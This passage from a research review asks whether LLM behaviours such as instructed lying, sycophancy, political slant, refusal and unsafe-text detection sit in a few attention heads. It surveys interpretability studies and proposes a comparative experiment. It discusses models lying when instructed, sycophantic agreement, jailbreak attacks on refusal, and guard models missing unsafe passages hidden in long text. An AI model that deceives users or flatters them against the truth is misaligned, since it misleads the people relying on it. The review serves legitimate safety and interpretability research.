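Heads also share much of their information. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, a head's queries, keys and values can often be reconstructed from a weighted sum of those of a few other heads. So a few hundred successful probes may be detecting the same few signals.

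Kim and colleagues counted heads from which slant can be read, while Huan and colleagues counted heads whose removal stops a lie. This difference alone may explain why the first count is in the hundreds and the second is 12. Kim and colleagues also steered the models towards either side by intervening on selected heads but, as with sycophancy, that doesn't show how many heads the models normally use.

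Other work on political slant doesn't point to a few middle-layer heads either. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best probe was on a head in layer 30 of 32, and they steered 256 heads, a quarter of the model's total. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that when a model adopts a liberal or conservative viewpoint, consistent representations form only in the second half of its layers.

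Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B rather than its attention heads, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probes distinguished the members' parties well from layer 14 onwards. Tam intervened at layer 18 because the direction was stable by then and enough later layers remained to respond to a change.

Removing the direction there produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning about patient care. Tam suggests that the slant may also exist elsewhere in the weights, occupy more than one dimension, or reappear in later layers. Any of these would be evidence against political slant having a single location, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

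### Gender bias and sentiment

The head-level approach is older than chat models. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2 models of several sizes. They used sentences about people in stereotyped occupations, swapped "he" for "she", and inserted the attention weights from one version into the run on the other. A small share of heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for most of the change in the model's preference for a stereotyped continuation. This test changes where a head attends but not the values it copies from there, so it can miss heads that attend to the same words in both versions but copy different values.

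In a 2023 follow-up, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues compared three methods of finding these components in GPT-2 small. The methods found largely overlapping sets. Fine-tuning only those components reduced gender bias and damaged general language modelling less than fine-tuning the whole model did. However, the results were sensitive to the choice of data set.

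Work on sentiment provides only indirect evidence about emotion, because recognising that a film review is negative is a much simpler task than adopting an angry or anxious tone through a long reply. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, and that a small subset of heads and neurons is involved. They also found that models summarise sentiment at neutral tokens such as punctuation and names, which may help explain why Pandey's shared heads attend to similar tokens.

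### Spreading safety over more heads

Refusal of harmful requests also appears to be concentrated in certain heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters depends heavily on a limited subset of heads, mainly in the middle and upper layers. They note that earlier work, which ranked heads by a different method, placed such heads mainly in early layers.

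They then tried to change this through training. Their method, attention head-level dropout, switches off a random half of the heads in every layer while the model trains on refusals, and doubles the outputs of the rest to keep the expected total the same. If refusal depended on one head, it would fail in half of the training passes. If any one of ten heads were enough, it would fail only when all ten were off, which happens in 1 pass in 1,024, so training favours having several heads that can each produce a refusal.

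The training data consist of the model's own replies to 256 harmful instructions and its replies to ordinary instructions. All heads stay on for the ordinary replies, which count for 80% of the objective and are meant to preserve the model's abilities.

The table shows percentages before and after training. The first pair of columns gives the lowest and highest rates of harmful replies under four attacks, which use prompts designed to get round a refusal. The last pair shows how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

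| Model | Harmful replies, before | Harmful replies, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Needless refusals, before | Needless refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100 | 0–0.7 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100 | 0–1.3 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100 | 0–2 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100 | 0.7–21 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 14.5 | 13.3 |

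Capability fell only slightly, by at most 2.5 points on any of seven benchmarks across four models. Refusal also depended less on any small set of heads, since harmful replies increased much more gradually as Huang and colleagues removed heads.

We can't be sure that dropout caused the improvement. The main results compare the trained models with the originals, which had no extra training on harmful instructions. The same training with every head switched on might have produced some of the improvement, and perhaps some of the spread over heads.

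Whatever the cause, a short round of training changed how much the behaviour depended on a few heads, while the architecture stayed the same. Training can therefore affect how many heads are behind a behaviour, even when the architecture and the behaviour are the same. If that also applies to sycophancy and persona, two models of the same design could support opposite views on whether these traits are located in a few heads, and the three persona heads in one release of a model might not be enough in the next.

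### Attention share and causal share

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured concentration in guard models, which screen text for other models by classifying it as safe or unsafe. They hid short unsafe passages in long neutral texts and recorded how much each head attended to the passage just before the model classified the text. In six guard models, the top 5% of heads accounted for 28.3% to 52.4% of all attention to the unsafe text, compared with the 5% expected if every head attended to it equally.

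That doesn't make them responsible for 28% to 52% of the verdict, because a head's contribution from a passage depends on both its attention weight and the size of the value it copies. For example, a head with a weight of 0.8 on a passage whose value has length 0.1 in the residual stream contributes 0.08, while a head with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 5 contributes 0.5.

An intervention in the same study is better evidence of the heads' influence. The researchers multiplied the attention to the unsafe passage in 5% of the heads, chosen by a different score that measured how consistently a head attended more to the passage than to the surrounding text. An eightfold increase added 6.4 percentage points to the share of unsafe passages the models caught, while the same change to random heads slightly lowered it. Showing the models only the unsafe passage raised the share from 47.8% to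 70.2%. So the selected heads do affect detection, but amplifying their attention to the passage gave less than a third of the improvement that came from removing the surrounding text.

Chen, Wu and Hu also compared each guard model with the general model it was trained from. The heads ranked similarly in both models, with correlations of at least 0.74, but attention to unsafe text was more concentrated in the guard model. Training seems to have strengthened existing heads. This is the opposite of what head-level dropout is meant to do, and it also suggests that concentration depends on training.

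### The behaviours compared

The table gives relative depth in brackets after the layers.

| Behaviour | Study | Model | How heads were ranked | Heads | Layers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | Campbell and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Patching all but one | 46 of 5,120 (0.9%) | 19–23 of 80 (0.24–0.29) | Insertion |
| Lying on instruction | Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy removal | 12 of 1,024 (1.2%) | Mainly 10–15 of 32 (0.31–0.47) | Removal |
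| Writing as a politician | Kim and colleagues | Three 7B models | Probes | Many or most in these layers | 10–20 of 32 (0.31–0.63) | Steering |
| Answers to political questions | Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Probes | 256 of 1,024 steered (25%) | Best head in 30 of 32 (0.94) | Steering |
| Gender bias | Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | Swapping attention weights | A small share | Middle | Insertion |
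| Refusing harmful requests | Huang and colleagues | Four 7–8B models | Score from activations | A limited subset | Middle and upper | Removal |
| Detecting unsafe text | Chen, Wu and Hu | Six guard models | Attention to unsafe text | Top 5% hold 28–52% of attention | Mainly 0.40–0.70 | Amplified attention |

The studies that report the fewest heads ranked them by intervening in the model, while the studies that report the most heads ranked them with probes. No behaviour in the table has been studied with both methods in the same model, so the table can't show that lying is concentrated in fewer heads than political slant.

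### Several behaviours under one name

The political studies measured at least three things: imitating a named politician, recognising an author's party, and answering questions about policy. A model could use different heads for each. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that placing political concepts on a single axis can confound them, so they use several dimensions. Huan and colleagues found different steering directions for white lies than for malicious ones, and for stating a falsehood than for leaving out the truth.

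*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's wrong claim, from genuine agreement, in which the claim is right, and from exaggerated praise. (Jain and colleagues instead divide sycophancy into three modes by motive.) The researchers found a direction in the residual stream for each behaviour from the difference in average activations. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10 of 48, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stays nearly orthogonal to both throughout, with a cosine similarity below 0.2.

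The early layers seem to represent only whether the reply agrees with the user, while later layers distinguish agreement with a right claim from agreement with a wrong one. But a reply that repeats the user's claim is true if the claim is right and false if it is wrong, so the later layers may just represent whether the reply is true, rather than sycophancy as such.

To test whether the behaviours are separate in their effects, the researchers steered along each direction. For every layer they calculated

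selectivity = |change in target behaviour| / |largest change in another behaviour|

and averaged the results. The ratios ranged from 6.7 to 36.8 across three models. Layers where the other behaviours hardly changed can dominate such an average, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio.

The starting rates also favour a high ratio. Before steering, the model agreed with every right claim and no wrong ones. If it had only one direction, for agreeing with the user in general, pushing up along it would raise sycophantic agreement from zero but couldn't raise genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Pushing down would lower genuine agreement but couldn't lower sycophantic agreement below zero. The researchers pushed up for sycophantic agreement and down for genuine agreement, so a single direction could have produced the same pattern.

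Two further experiments support the view that these behaviours have separate directions. In the first, the researchers removed the other behaviours' directions from the one they were using, and steering still worked, which a single shared direction would not explain. In the second, they steered Qwen3-30B on TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer. Before steering, the model agreed with wrong suggestions in 49.8% of replies and with right ones in 5.8%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the first figure by 4.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.2.

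The paper reports a selectivity of about 26 for this test, but the two behaviours started at very different rates. Sycophantic agreement lost about 9% of its starting rate and genuine agreement about 3%, a ratio of less than three (a calculation not in the paper). The evidence for two separate kinds of agreement is substantial, but weaker than the strong evidence that praise is separate from agreement.

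Even if these behaviours are separate, earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. According to the paper, this is because an average direction overlaps with all the behaviours in the data. Suppose agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), and half the examples show each. The average difference is (0.5, 0.5), and steering along it increases both. For example, Izawa and colleagues steered a sycophantic persona that mixed flattery and agreement.

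### How the label changes the count

The directions in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* are in the residual stream, so they don't show how many attention heads are involved. But if a label covers several behaviours, the number of heads that seem to be involved can depend on how many of those behaviours are tested.

A hypothetical model has nine sycophancy heads. Three make it retract answers, three make it praise the user and three make it endorse opinions. Each of the three retraction heads responds to a different objection: "are you sure?", "I don't think that's right" and "my teacher disagrees". Within each group, the heads contribute equally, and none compensates for the loss of another. A researcher counts how many heads must be disabled to remove 80% of the measured effect.

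| Test set | Heads needed |
|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all three behaviours | 8 |
| Retractions only, with all three objections | 3 |
| Retractions after "are you sure?" only | 1 |

The model is the same in every row. On the broadest test, removing the three retraction heads eliminates only a third of the effect, so a researcher might conclude that sycophancy is distributed across the model. On the narrowest test, a single head seems to control sycophancy, although removing it would not make the model less sycophantic towards a user who mentions a teacher.

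Both errors could affect the evidence in this debate. The retraction experiments by Genadi and colleagues resemble the last row, since they use one kind of objection. Jain and colleagues tested many social situations and three modes, so their tests are closer to the first row. The greedy search for lying heads could also be too narrow if it found heads that respond to words such as "lie" and "deceive" in the prompt. A broad test can also mislead if all its prompts share a format, because heads that respond to the format would then matter for every behaviour and look like a general mechanism.

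### Several traits in one model

Llama-3.1-8B would suit a fair comparison. Researchers have reported persona heads in its layer 14, important lying heads in layers 13 and 15, and a political head in layer 30, but each group used its own method. A single study could cover retractions, praise, agreement with wrong claims, lying on instruction, a humorous persona and answers to political questions. It should also include two controls without social content: the sentiment of film reviews and an instruction to answer in French.

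Researchers would rank all 1,024 heads for each of the eight behaviours by patching the heads one at a time into runs without the behaviour. With 150 pairs of conversations per behaviour, this would take about 1.2 million runs. They would then remove between 5 and 100 of the top heads on each list, using the controls proposed earlier for Gemma-2-9B. After each removal, they would measure all eight behaviours on newly worded prompts.

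The full grid is the informative result because it shows how much removing the heads for one behaviour changes each of the others. If removing the ten heads for lying stopped lies and little else, and the same held for the other lists, each behaviour would have its own small set of heads. If removing the heads for lying also weakened the persona and stopped the model from answering in French, they would be heads for following instructions. If praise and retraction depended on different heads, "sycophancy" would be too broad a label for a claim about location. If no list of ten had much effect but lists of a hundred did, the behaviours would be spread across many heads in this model, and the small numbers of heads reported in earlier studies would need another explanation.

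The study should also include cases where no one asks for the behaviour, to separate the trait from the instruction that produces it. For lying, it could use the sales agent, and for persona, a model that acquired its manner through training. Repeating the head removals after training with head-level dropout, and after the same training without it, would show how much of any concentration in a few heads comes from training.
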